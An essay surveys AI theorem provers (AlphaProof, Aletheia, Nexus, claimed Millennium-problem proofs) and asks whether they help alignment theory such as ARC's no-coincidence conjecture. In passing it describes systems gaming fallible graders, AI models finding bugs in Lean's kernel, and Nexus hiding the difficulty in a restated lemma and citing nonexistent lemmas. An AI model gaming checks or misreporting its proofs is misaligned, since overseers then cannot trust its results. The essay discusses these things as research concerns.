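# Whether AI progress in formal mathematics helps theoretical alignment research

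## What theoretical alignment research is and where proof enters it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour. They score a system's outputs and adjust its internal numbers until the scores improve. The scores stand in for what the developers want, but a system can score well without doing it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a content recommender. Its developers want it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined, and they measure success by time spent on the platform. Material that makes people angry or anxious then scores well because it holds their attention.

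Better scoring does not obviously solve this. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that penalties for bad behaviour may only produce a system that tries harder to avoid the penalty, and such a system would look fine in every test.

Most alignment research is experimental. Theoretical alignment research relies more on mathematics and conceptual analysis, and its appeal is that it might provide assurance that tests cannot. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and evaluation will carry over to situations that nobody can test in advance. It criticises the AI companies' methods because, although they work, they give little insight into when they will stop working.

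AI systems have become very good at proving theorems, which is one part of what theorists do. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) list the Riemann hypothesis among the problems solved this year with substantial help from AI, and they conclude that finding proofs is no longer the main bottleneck in mathematics. Whether the same is true of alignment theory depends on how much of that theory consists of finding proofs.

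### The main research programmes

*Agent foundations* looks for basic definitions and theorems about how agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, should reason, decide and trust their successors. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes the aim as new theory for understanding minds, good enough to ask precise questions about how a superintelligent system will behave after it has learned a great deal and modified itself. One past result is logical induction, a way for a reasoner with limited computing power to assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

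The aim of Vanessa Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda* is a general mathematical theory of agents that learn. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says this theory is meant to yield formal proofs that particular alignment methods work under clearly defined assumptions.

ARC works on *heuristic arguments*. It aims to estimate how a neural network will behave by reasoning from its weights, the numbers learned in training, rather than extrapolating from a sample of its outputs. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour even if it is too rare to appear in any sample of feasible size.

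*Singular learning theory* is a branch of statistics that Timaeus applies to alignment. In a large network, a huge number of parameter settings fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data, and the theory uses geometry to study which of them learning favours. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. As the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of settings that fit to within $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means that more settings fit well. For example, an ordinary bowl-shaped error in two parameters has $\lambda = 1$, while the error $a^2b^2$, which is zero along two lines, has $\lambda = 1/2$. This matters for safety because a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different situation, as UK AISI's *Learning Theory* page points out.

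The theory of *scalable oversight* is about how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In debate, its best-known proposal, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the hope is that true claims are easier to argue for compellingly than false ones. Theorists in this area try to prove asymptotic guarantees that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level.

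Parts of oversight theory can borrow definitions that computer scientists and economists settled long ago. Roth's graduate course outline in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* groups debate with interactive verification and treats learning from human feedback as a voting problem, with Arrow's impossibility theorem on the reading list. Agent foundations has much less to borrow. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo mentions that it inherits questions such as what it means to have goals, and remarks that questions in this form are accessible to everyone but too imprecise to be tractable.

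### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Lean is the one that people most often combine with AI. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a summer-school lecture (Stoskopf, 2026), describes the basic exchange between a language model and a proof assistant. The model proposes a step towards a formal goal held in the assistant. The assistant checks the step and returns either an error or a new goal, and this repeats until no goals remain.

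This arrangement is useful because nobody has to trust the model. A proof that passes the check is valid no matter how many wrong attempts came before it. Mathematicians valued this property before AI was involved. Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes how the Polymath Project, an attempt at crowdsourced mathematics, could grow only as far as human moderators could check the work, and explains that proof assistants remove that limit. Whether a proof passes is also a good training signal. It is a *verifiable reward*, one that a program can compute reliably, so developers can train a model on it at great scale.

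A proof assistant such as Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions someone typed in. Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee that an AI system never deletes a file without permission, but carelessly defines "permission" so that any request counts, including the system's own. Lean will accept a short, correct proof of the guarantee, even though the system can authorize its own deletions. Levine describes a milder and more likely case, in which a tool returns a valid formal proof of a statement weaker than the one the mathematician had in mind. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a formal statement means and what its author intended.

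AI can translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, which is called *autoformalization*, but the translation often changes the meaning. According to *AIProver* (2026), the best agent on one research-level benchmark produced statements that compiled 61.8% of the time and matched the original meaning 11.2% of the time. Stoskopf also warns against equating a proof with a formalized theory. Most benchmarks test whether a system can prove one self-contained statement, which is much less work than formalizing a twenty-page paper.

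### The five stages of a piece of theory

Proving is one of five stages of theoretical work. The researcher chooses a question, defines its objects, states a claim, proves it, and checks what the proof implies about real systems. The history of the word "computable" includes all five.

1. **Choosing a question.** In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide, for any statement of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation.
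2. **Defining its objects.** Nobody had said exactly what a mechanical procedure was. A positive answer would not have needed a definition, since anyone could have exhibited a procedure and let others try it. A negative answer is a claim about every possible procedure, and so it did. In 1936 Alan Turing supplied one by analysing what a human clerk does with pencil and paper: look at a symbol, be in one of finitely many states of mind, write something, move along. The result was the Turing machine.
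3. **Stating a claim.** No Turing machine decides validity.
4. **Proving it.** The heart of the argument, in its modern form, takes a few lines. Suppose a machine could predict whether any given machine eventually stops. Build another that consults this predictor about itself and then does the opposite. The prediction is wrong, so no such predictor exists, and a translation into logic settles Hilbert's question.
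5. **Checking what the proof says about real systems.** Does every real mechanical procedure correspond to some Turing machine? No proof can settle this, because one side of the comparison is informal. The evidence is of another kind. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative answer shortly before Turing through a quite different definition, Turing showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions, and nobody has since found a procedure that escapes them.

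A perfect theorem prover would have been little use to Hilbert for his decision problem in 1928, because "algorithm" had no formal definition and so there was no precise statement to give the prover. Church later proposed a definition, but Kurt Gödel found it unconvincing. Only Turing's analysis persuaded him, although the two definitions are mathematically equivalent. Turing argued from what human clerks do when they calculate, and a proof assistant cannot check an argument like that.

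In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), who works in that field, takes computability as its model. Altair argues that once theorists had a definition of computation that captured what engineers wanted to build, they could make progress on important questions without checking back against reality. Agent foundations researchers are still looking for the corresponding definitions. A reply to the post objects that computation may be an exception, since many intuitive notions have never been neatly formalized and people remember the ones that were. The objection seems right. Turing's success shows that a vague and important idea can have a precise definition, but a single case, picked because it worked, is poor evidence of how often that happens or whether "agent" is such an idea.

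Researchers also move back and forth between the stages. A failed proof attempt often exposes a bad definition, which the researcher then changes. ARC works at several stages at once. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain simple networks more efficiently than sampling does, for typical settings of their weights, but the ARC researcher who describes it admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the whole approach.

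The proof is sometimes a small part of the work behind a theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he ranks second among his own results. Once the right preliminaries are in place, its proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal because he left research before he found the energy to tidy up the preliminaries.

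For alignment, the last stage matters most, and a correct proof can leave much of it undone. The central theorem of singular learning theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, but companies train their models by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error. Levine calls it an open question whether the geometry also predicts what gradient descent finds. Similarly, a theorem about debate might show that honest play is the stable outcome of the game, but Resolution points out that this is useless if practical training never reaches that outcome.

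### Kosoy's comment, and two meanings of transfer

The idea that AI provers could help alignment theory predates their most famous results. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, together with a companion program for geometry, had performed at silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Kosoy responded in an online comment that proof assistants of this kind, if they became good enough, would "supercharge" agent foundations research and might make the difference between its success and failure. She had in mind a hypothetical safety-conscious project that kept its methods private, and said explicitly that she was not endorsing such work at DeepMind.

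In the same comment, Kosoy gave the main reservation, which is that agent foundations does not reduce to solving formally stated problems. Kosoy wrote that much of the work is a search for the right formalizations, and that proofs are one critical step in that iterative process. Faster proofs can still help with the search. If a researcher can use a machine to work out what follows from a candidate definition within hours, they can test definitions faster, even though the machine proposes none of them.

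Within days of the announcement, Rischel (2024) similarly argued in *The Age of Proofs is over* that machines would soon take over proof search, leaving mathematicians mainly to produce definitions. Rischel noted that people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. In an example from AI safety, automatic search may well find a proof that a system is safe within a formal model of its surroundings, but somebody still has to build that model so that others can be confident it is accurate.

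Kosoy and Rischel were both writing about *use as a tool*, in which researchers give an AI prover their own problems and get back proofs or counterexamples. This has begun. *Returning to ARC* says that ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work, and the organization is hiring someone to automate more of it. In agent foundations, Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, but he does not know how much AI will help.

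A different hope is *carry-over of skill*, meaning that training on mathematics makes a system better at work that no program can check, such as picking a fruitful definition or noticing that a question is not worth asking. In the replies to Kosoy's comment, this came up as a worry, because methods developed for provers might help build general models that reason better about everything. Another commenter doubted that this would be straightforward, since outside mathematics there is no easy supply of automatically checked examples to train on. Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation, concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

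One kind of transfer can occur without the other. A system could prove every lemma Kosoy gives it but be unable to suggest which lemma she should want next. That would not be a serious limitation for research that already has many precise problems waiting to be solved. Kosoy's notes on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describe research like this, with more "shovel-ready" open problems than researchers to work on them. But in the 2026 forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter judges many alignment problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and says that many problems in decision theory and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, are ill-defined. Kosoy and the commenter could both be right, since they are mostly talking about different problems.

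## How AI systems came to prove research-level theorems

AI provers learn from millions of precisely stated problems, and the training works because a program can check every attempt. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the training of AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that prompted Kosoy's comment.

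### AlphaProof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. A position consists of the goals left to prove and the assumptions available for proving them. A move is a *tactic*, a short Lean command that carries out one step of an argument, such as splitting a claim into cases. Lean runs the tactic and returns the next position, and the game ends when no goals remain or time runs out.

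AlphaProof loses one point for each move, so shorter proofs score higher. When a move splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, only the longest branch counts. Suppose one split leaves two parts that take 2 and 6 further moves, and another leaves two that take 4 each. Both proofs need 8 more moves, but the first scores −6 from that point and the second −4. This scoring therefore favors proofs that split a hard problem into parts of similar difficulty.

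A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes a partial proof as input, suggests promising next steps, and estimates how far the proof is from being finished. A search program uses the suggestions and the estimate to decide which steps to explore, as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero did with moves in chess and Go.

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, then on roughly 300,000 single steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's community library. After that the network had to learn from its own attempts. Unlike chess, where every game starts from the same position, this required many different theorems to attempt, and people had written far too few in Lean. So DeepMind had a language model translate about 1 million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little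 harm, since the network could still try to prove or refute a statement that distorted the original problem.

AlphaProof then entered its main training loop, in which it tried to prove or disprove statements and Lean checked the results. The network trained on the successful attempts, got better at choosing proof steps, and could then prove or disprove statements it had failed on earlier. This phase used about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

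For the hardest problems, a model also generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search per problem and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training.

AlphaProof had a good deal of help at the 2024 Olympiad, beyond the hand translation that Rischel noted. Several of the five non-geometry problems asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that..."), so Google's Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof eliminated most of the wrong ones by refuting them. It then solved three of the five problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days of computing. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing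 the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point below gold. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

### Why a mechanical checker made progress fast

Lean usually checks a proof in seconds or minutes, so a system can learn from millions of attempts. Any valid proof counts as a success, so the system does not have to imitate human proofs.

A checker is also hard to fool. A system trained against a grader that is easy to fool learns to write whatever scores well, which is a general concern in alignment research. With Lean, the easiest way to get the reward is nearly always to find a proof, and the exception would be a bug in the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found a burst of such bugs in 2026, some of them in Lean's *kernel*, the small component that ultimately decides whether a proof is accepted. Breitner had not seen an agent try to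 exploit one without being asked.

This kind of training produced large gains. On miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems in Lean, the best system before the 2024 Olympiad solved 43.4%. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version with two chip-minutes per problem. By the end of training, it could also solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that rate even with vastly more steps.

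### Proofs in ordinary language

Only a tiny part of the research literature is available in Lean. A system that works in ordinary language can draw on everything mathematicians have written, but its proofs are harder to check.

For problems with a definite answer, developers can compare the model's final answer with a known solution. This reward is still verifiable, but it is weaker than a Lean check because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument. It also doesn't work for proof problems, which have no final answer to compare. For those, developers use another model to judge the steps, often against a reference proof, but that model also makes mistakes.

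In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*). Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that searches for proofs in Lean, reached the same level that year. Progress was just as quick on harder problems. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's o3-mini had solved 4% of the unpublished research-level problems in the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, GPT-5 had solved 15% and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38%.

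In both kinds of training, the signal was whether an answer to a given question was right, so no one had to say what makes a theorem interesting or a definition good.

### Agents that draft, criticise and repair

Models are poor at writing long proofs in a single pass, because one bad step invalidates everything after it. Developers therefore build *agents*, programs that call a model many times and give it tools and a memory. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with three parts that all work in ordinary language. A generator drafts a solution, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser repairs them. If no solution passes the verifier, Aletheia may return nothing.

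Rethlas, the agent that Ju and colleagues built, works in a similar way. They report that its verifier checks for skipped steps and treats an unused assumption as a possible sign of a missing argument. The verifier also looks up each theorem the proof cites to confirm that it exists and uses its terms in the same sense as the proof does. When the generator is stuck, it can build toy examples, look for counterexamples, or query a search engine of 13.6 million mathematical statements. Later agents spread the work more widely. *Danus*, one of the systems that *Turing Agent* (2026) surveys, runs parallel workers that share a graph of established facts, but a language model decides what counts as established.

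That is the weak point of the design. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes agents of this kind as prone to missing subtle gaps when they grade their own long proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), avoids this problem by once again using Lean to check proofs. The user supplies a Lean file with the definitions, the target theorem and a placeholder for the proof. A language model rewrites the proof, Lean returns error messages, and the model tries again. After each unsuccessful session, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

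The most elaborate version of Nexus can also pass small subgoals to AlphaProof, and it keeps a pool of unfinished proofs to build on. Lean only checks whether a proof passes, so it cannot rank unfinished ones. Instead, cheaper models compare the unfinished proofs with each other and assign them ratings like those of chess players.

One of its successes was Erdős problem 125. Let $A$ be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let $B$ be the same for base 4. The problem is whether the sums $a + b$ have positive lower density, that is, whether

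$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{|(A+B)\cap[1,N]|}{N} > 0.$$

Counting alone does not settle this, because up to $N$ there are about $N^{0.63}$ numbers in $A$ and $N^{0.5}$ in $B$, which gives more than enough pairs to cover every number. The agent guessed that the answer was no and sketched a proof. AlphaProof proved the bounds on the sizes of the sets but failed on the main lemma. The agent then broke that lemma into smaller pieces. The plan was to find powers with $3^k \approx 4^m$, where the two number systems nearly line up, and then show that the sums leave gaps at those scales. AlphaProof proved the pieces, and the whole file passed.

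When Nexus failed, it often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the target in other words, and telling it not to do this made no difference. It also relied on lemmas from the literature that did not exist. These gaps stay visible in Lean as placeholders, whereas an expert would have had to catch them in an ordinary-language proof.

The simplest version of Nexus, a language model and Lean with no AlphaProof and no pool, later solved all nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. The test slightly favored the simple version because it covered only problems already known to be solvable by such a system, and the simple version cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof by itself solved none of the nine, and neither did smaller language models in the same loop. By 2026 a strong general model with a checker had overtaken the specialized prover. *OEIS Open* (2026),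 a study of conjectures about integer sequences, went further in the same direction, with an agent that has little more than Lean, some standard mathematical software and a budget, typically \$50 per conjecture.

### First Proof and the Erdős problems

Olympiad problems are designed to be solved in a few hours. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians led by Mohammed Abouzaid released First Proof, a set of ten questions, mostly lemmas, from their own research, and gave entrants eight days to answer them. The group had solved all ten but had not published the solutions, so no model could have had access to them.

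Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, entered the ten problems unaltered into two versions of Aletheia. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Experts judged four of one version's answers correct and five of the other's. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six correct out of ten, although two of the seven experts on one problem thought the proof left out too much detail. Three of the twelve answers were therefore wrong, even though Aletheia's own verifier and an additional automatic review had passed them. One of these contained an error that a referee might miss, using a divisibility fact about certain spaces without the finiteness condition that makes it true.

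The proportion of bad answers was much higher when problems were really open. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues online. In December 2025 DeepMind ran an earlier Aletheia on the 700 that Bloom's site still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the full tally, including the failures:

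| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Answers that human graders could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The gap between 63 and 13 comes from misread or badly worded questions. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions were new, though the team later counted only four, and its experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own. The best concerned a question Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980 about when sums of the form $\sum 1/(a_n a_{n+1})$ are irrational. Aletheia and several mathematicians later extended that solution into a paper.

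First Proof and the Erdős run are not directly comparable, because each First Proof question had a proof that its author had already found, while an open Erdős problem may have no proof within anyone's reach. The Erdős run does show how much work an unreliable prover creates for experts, who had to sift 212 plausible answers to find a handful of new results. The slowest part was checking whether results were new.

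Lean removes much of the sifting. Nexus tried 353 Erdős problems that already had Lean statements and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. Experts checked that each Lean statement matched the original question but did not have to referee the proofs. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 failures. Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. In October 2026 another prover, *h1* (2026), proved eight open statements from a public collection in Lean, two of them after someone had corrected the wording.

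### The famous conjectures

In the spring of 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that AI systems still could not solve most Erdős problems, let alone problems that need extensive new theory, but this assessment was out of date within a few months.

On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), concludes that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time. For about 90 years mathematicians had been asking whether this could happen, and the Clay Institute made it a prize problem in 2000. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, reports that OpenAI's mathematicians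 directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. The work took 88 hours, according to *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), in The Straits Times. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum $\zeta(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero has real part $1/2$, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that he released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional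 paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers checked the proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including a formally verified one that Breitner had just created.

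Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. Torres notes that Konstantin Kakaes, in Quanta Magazine, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The result is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

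AI has also had a hand in settling four other well-known questions, and each of them is old:

- **The six-sphere.** In the 1940s Heinz Hopf raised the question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning a consistent way to describe every patch of it with complex coordinates. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) cites a paper by Alpöge on the six-sphere and a Lean formalization of the solution by Boris Alexeev.
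- **The Jacobian conjecture.** Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is a nonzero constant. The answer is no, by counterexample. An explicit counterexample is easy to verify: compute the determinant, then exhibit two points that the map sends to the same place.
- **Unit distances.** Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$.
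- **Cycle double cover.** This conjecture from the 1970s concerns networks in which no single edge is the only link between two parts. It states that every such network has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

### Formalizing proofs that people already had

Other agents translate existing human proofs into Lean. They receive the argument as well as the statement, so success is weaker evidence that they can devise proofs themselves, but some of these projects are large. Gauss, an agent from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines to verify the sphere-packing theorems recognized with a Fields Medal. For dimension 8 it built on a detailed human-written plan, and for dimension 24 it worked from the original paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines.

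Automatic formalization also makes agents that write proofs in ordinary language more trustworthy. Ju and colleagues pair one such agent, Rethlas, with a second, Archon, which translates its proofs into Lean and fills the gaps. The two agents settled a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, with essentially no human involvement. Rethlas found a key lemma through its search engine, and Archon supplied steps missing from both Rethlas's proof and the references it cited.

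### What the systems were given

In nearly all of these cases, people had stated the question and defined its terms before any AI system started work. They had written some of the questions in Lean, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Erdős problems that Nexus attempted. The others were in ordinary mathematical language, but their terms had settled meanings.

The systems do write their own definitions while working on a proof. Nexus, for example, may add any helper definitions to the file as long as it leaves the target theorem unchanged. These definitions are easy to test, because each is good if it helps prove the theorem. A researcher who wants to define "agent" or "goal" has no fixed theorem to test the definition against.

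A few results are partial exceptions, in which a machine helped shape the statement itself. In the clearest case, from optimization, Tsoukalas and colleagues asked Nexus to prove that an algorithm for two-player minimization and maximization problems converges at the rate $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. They left blank the schedule that sets the size of each step, and the agent found a new schedule and the proof that it works at the same time. In graph theory, experiments with another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, helped the team formulate two variants of an old conjecture about reconstructing a network from its parts, and Nexus proved one of them. Nexus also proved a conjecture about spanning trees that the computer program Graffiti had generated in 1996.

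Ju and colleagues describe a case that looks more like ordinary research. Mathematicians exploring a problem in number theory gave Rethlas some conjectures. It proved them, showed that one assumption was unnecessary, replaced a qualitative condition with a more explicit one, and built a counterexample to show what goes wrong without another condition. The mathematicians had chosen the question and its concepts, but the resulting theorem was better than the one they had asked for.

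## Alignment questions that are already mathematical statements

AI provers need questions whose terms are already defined, and parts of alignment theory can supply them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has produced many such questions. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor with a background in statistical physics describes spending two weeks there, finding the problems "astonishingly concrete" and seeing researchers argue over combinatorics at a whiteboard. The problems serve a less concrete goal, which is to estimate the risk of catastrophes too rare to show up in tests.

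### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, rather than 10%, most mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could find a proof. A trained neural network is surprising in the same way, because it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights. ARC is betting that there is always an explanation for this, in a form that an algorithm can use.

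Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* restates it for *reversible circuits*, which turn a string of bits into another string of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit on $3n$ bits. The property $P(C)$ holds if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

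That would be an extraordinary accident for a random circuit. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, about a million inputs each have a 1-in-1,024 chance, and the probability that all of them miss is roughly $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones.

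The conjecture is that there is a *verifier* $V$, a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. $V$ takes a circuit $C$ and an *advice string* $\pi$, and either accepts or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit $C$ with the property $P(C)$, some advice string of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes $V$ accept.

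The advice string is meant to point out the structure that explains the property, such as "this circuit flips every bit". The first condition then means that every circuit with the property has an explanation, and the second prevents $V$ from accepting everything.

ARC needed several attempts to find this wording. It began with circuits that have one output bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so a constant output is unsurprising. A verifier could also use the trick of trying a few inputs and accepting if every output was 1. ARC then tried circuits that turn $2n$ bits into $n$ bits and never output all zeros. This ruled out the trick, since an all-zero output can be too rare to find by sampling, but the random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits appear to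 solve that problem too. ARC would change the statement again if someone found a new trick.

The verifier must also be allowed some mistakes. Take a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ distinct cases now matter, so the chance that they all miss, which gives the circuit the property, is about $1/e$, or 37%. The untouched bits are the only structure the advice could describe. If $V$ accepts a circuit because of them, it will also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

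Changing 99% to 100%, so that $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which a "no" answer has one. For any ordinary circuit $B$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of $n$ bits, $(x, y, z)$, that leaves $z$ alone when $B(x) = 1$ and flips every bit of $z$ when $B(x) = 0$. An input with $z = 0$ keeps its final zeros exactly when $B(x) = 1$, so the reversible circuit has the property exactly when $B$ never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this condition the wrong way round, an error that Lean would catch.) With an error-free $V$, every circuit that never outputs 1 would therefore have a short certificate of that fact, which is possible only if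 NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

The conjecture is precise, but a prover may never settle it. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Refuting it would also be very hard, because a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, a major open problem. If NP did equal coNP, a verifier could accept exactly the circuits with the property, and the conjecture would hold, given that 99% of random circuits lack the property.

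Provers are better suited to related problems. A researcher could propose a particular $V$ and have a prover try to prove that it meets the 99% condition, or have it look for a trick verifier that satisfies the conjecture's wording without explaining anything. ARC considers it realistic to find a $V$ that probably works, even if nobody can prove that it does. Finding one would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments, as Lean is for proofs. If the conjecture turned out to be false for an interesting reason, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

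### The matching sampling principle

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* presents the *matching sampling principle*, which concerns what an algorithm could do with those explanations. Suppose that developers have a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and they want to know how often the model triggers it so that they can train the model to do so less. They cannot feasibly estimate this by running the model on random inputs if catastrophes are rare enough.

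Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose that the detector fires only when three independent events occur together, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. An algorithm that uses this structure can estimate each event's probability separately with about three million samples in total, while sampling catastrophes directly would take about $10^{18}$.

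The principle concerns a network $M_\theta(c, x)$ with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a "context" that picks out which question to ask about the network. For every network design there should be an estimator $G$, and for every choice of weights there should be an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

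1. $G$ takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. On average over contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:
$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. $G$ is "mechanistic".

The contexts are there to close a loophole. With only one question to answer, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

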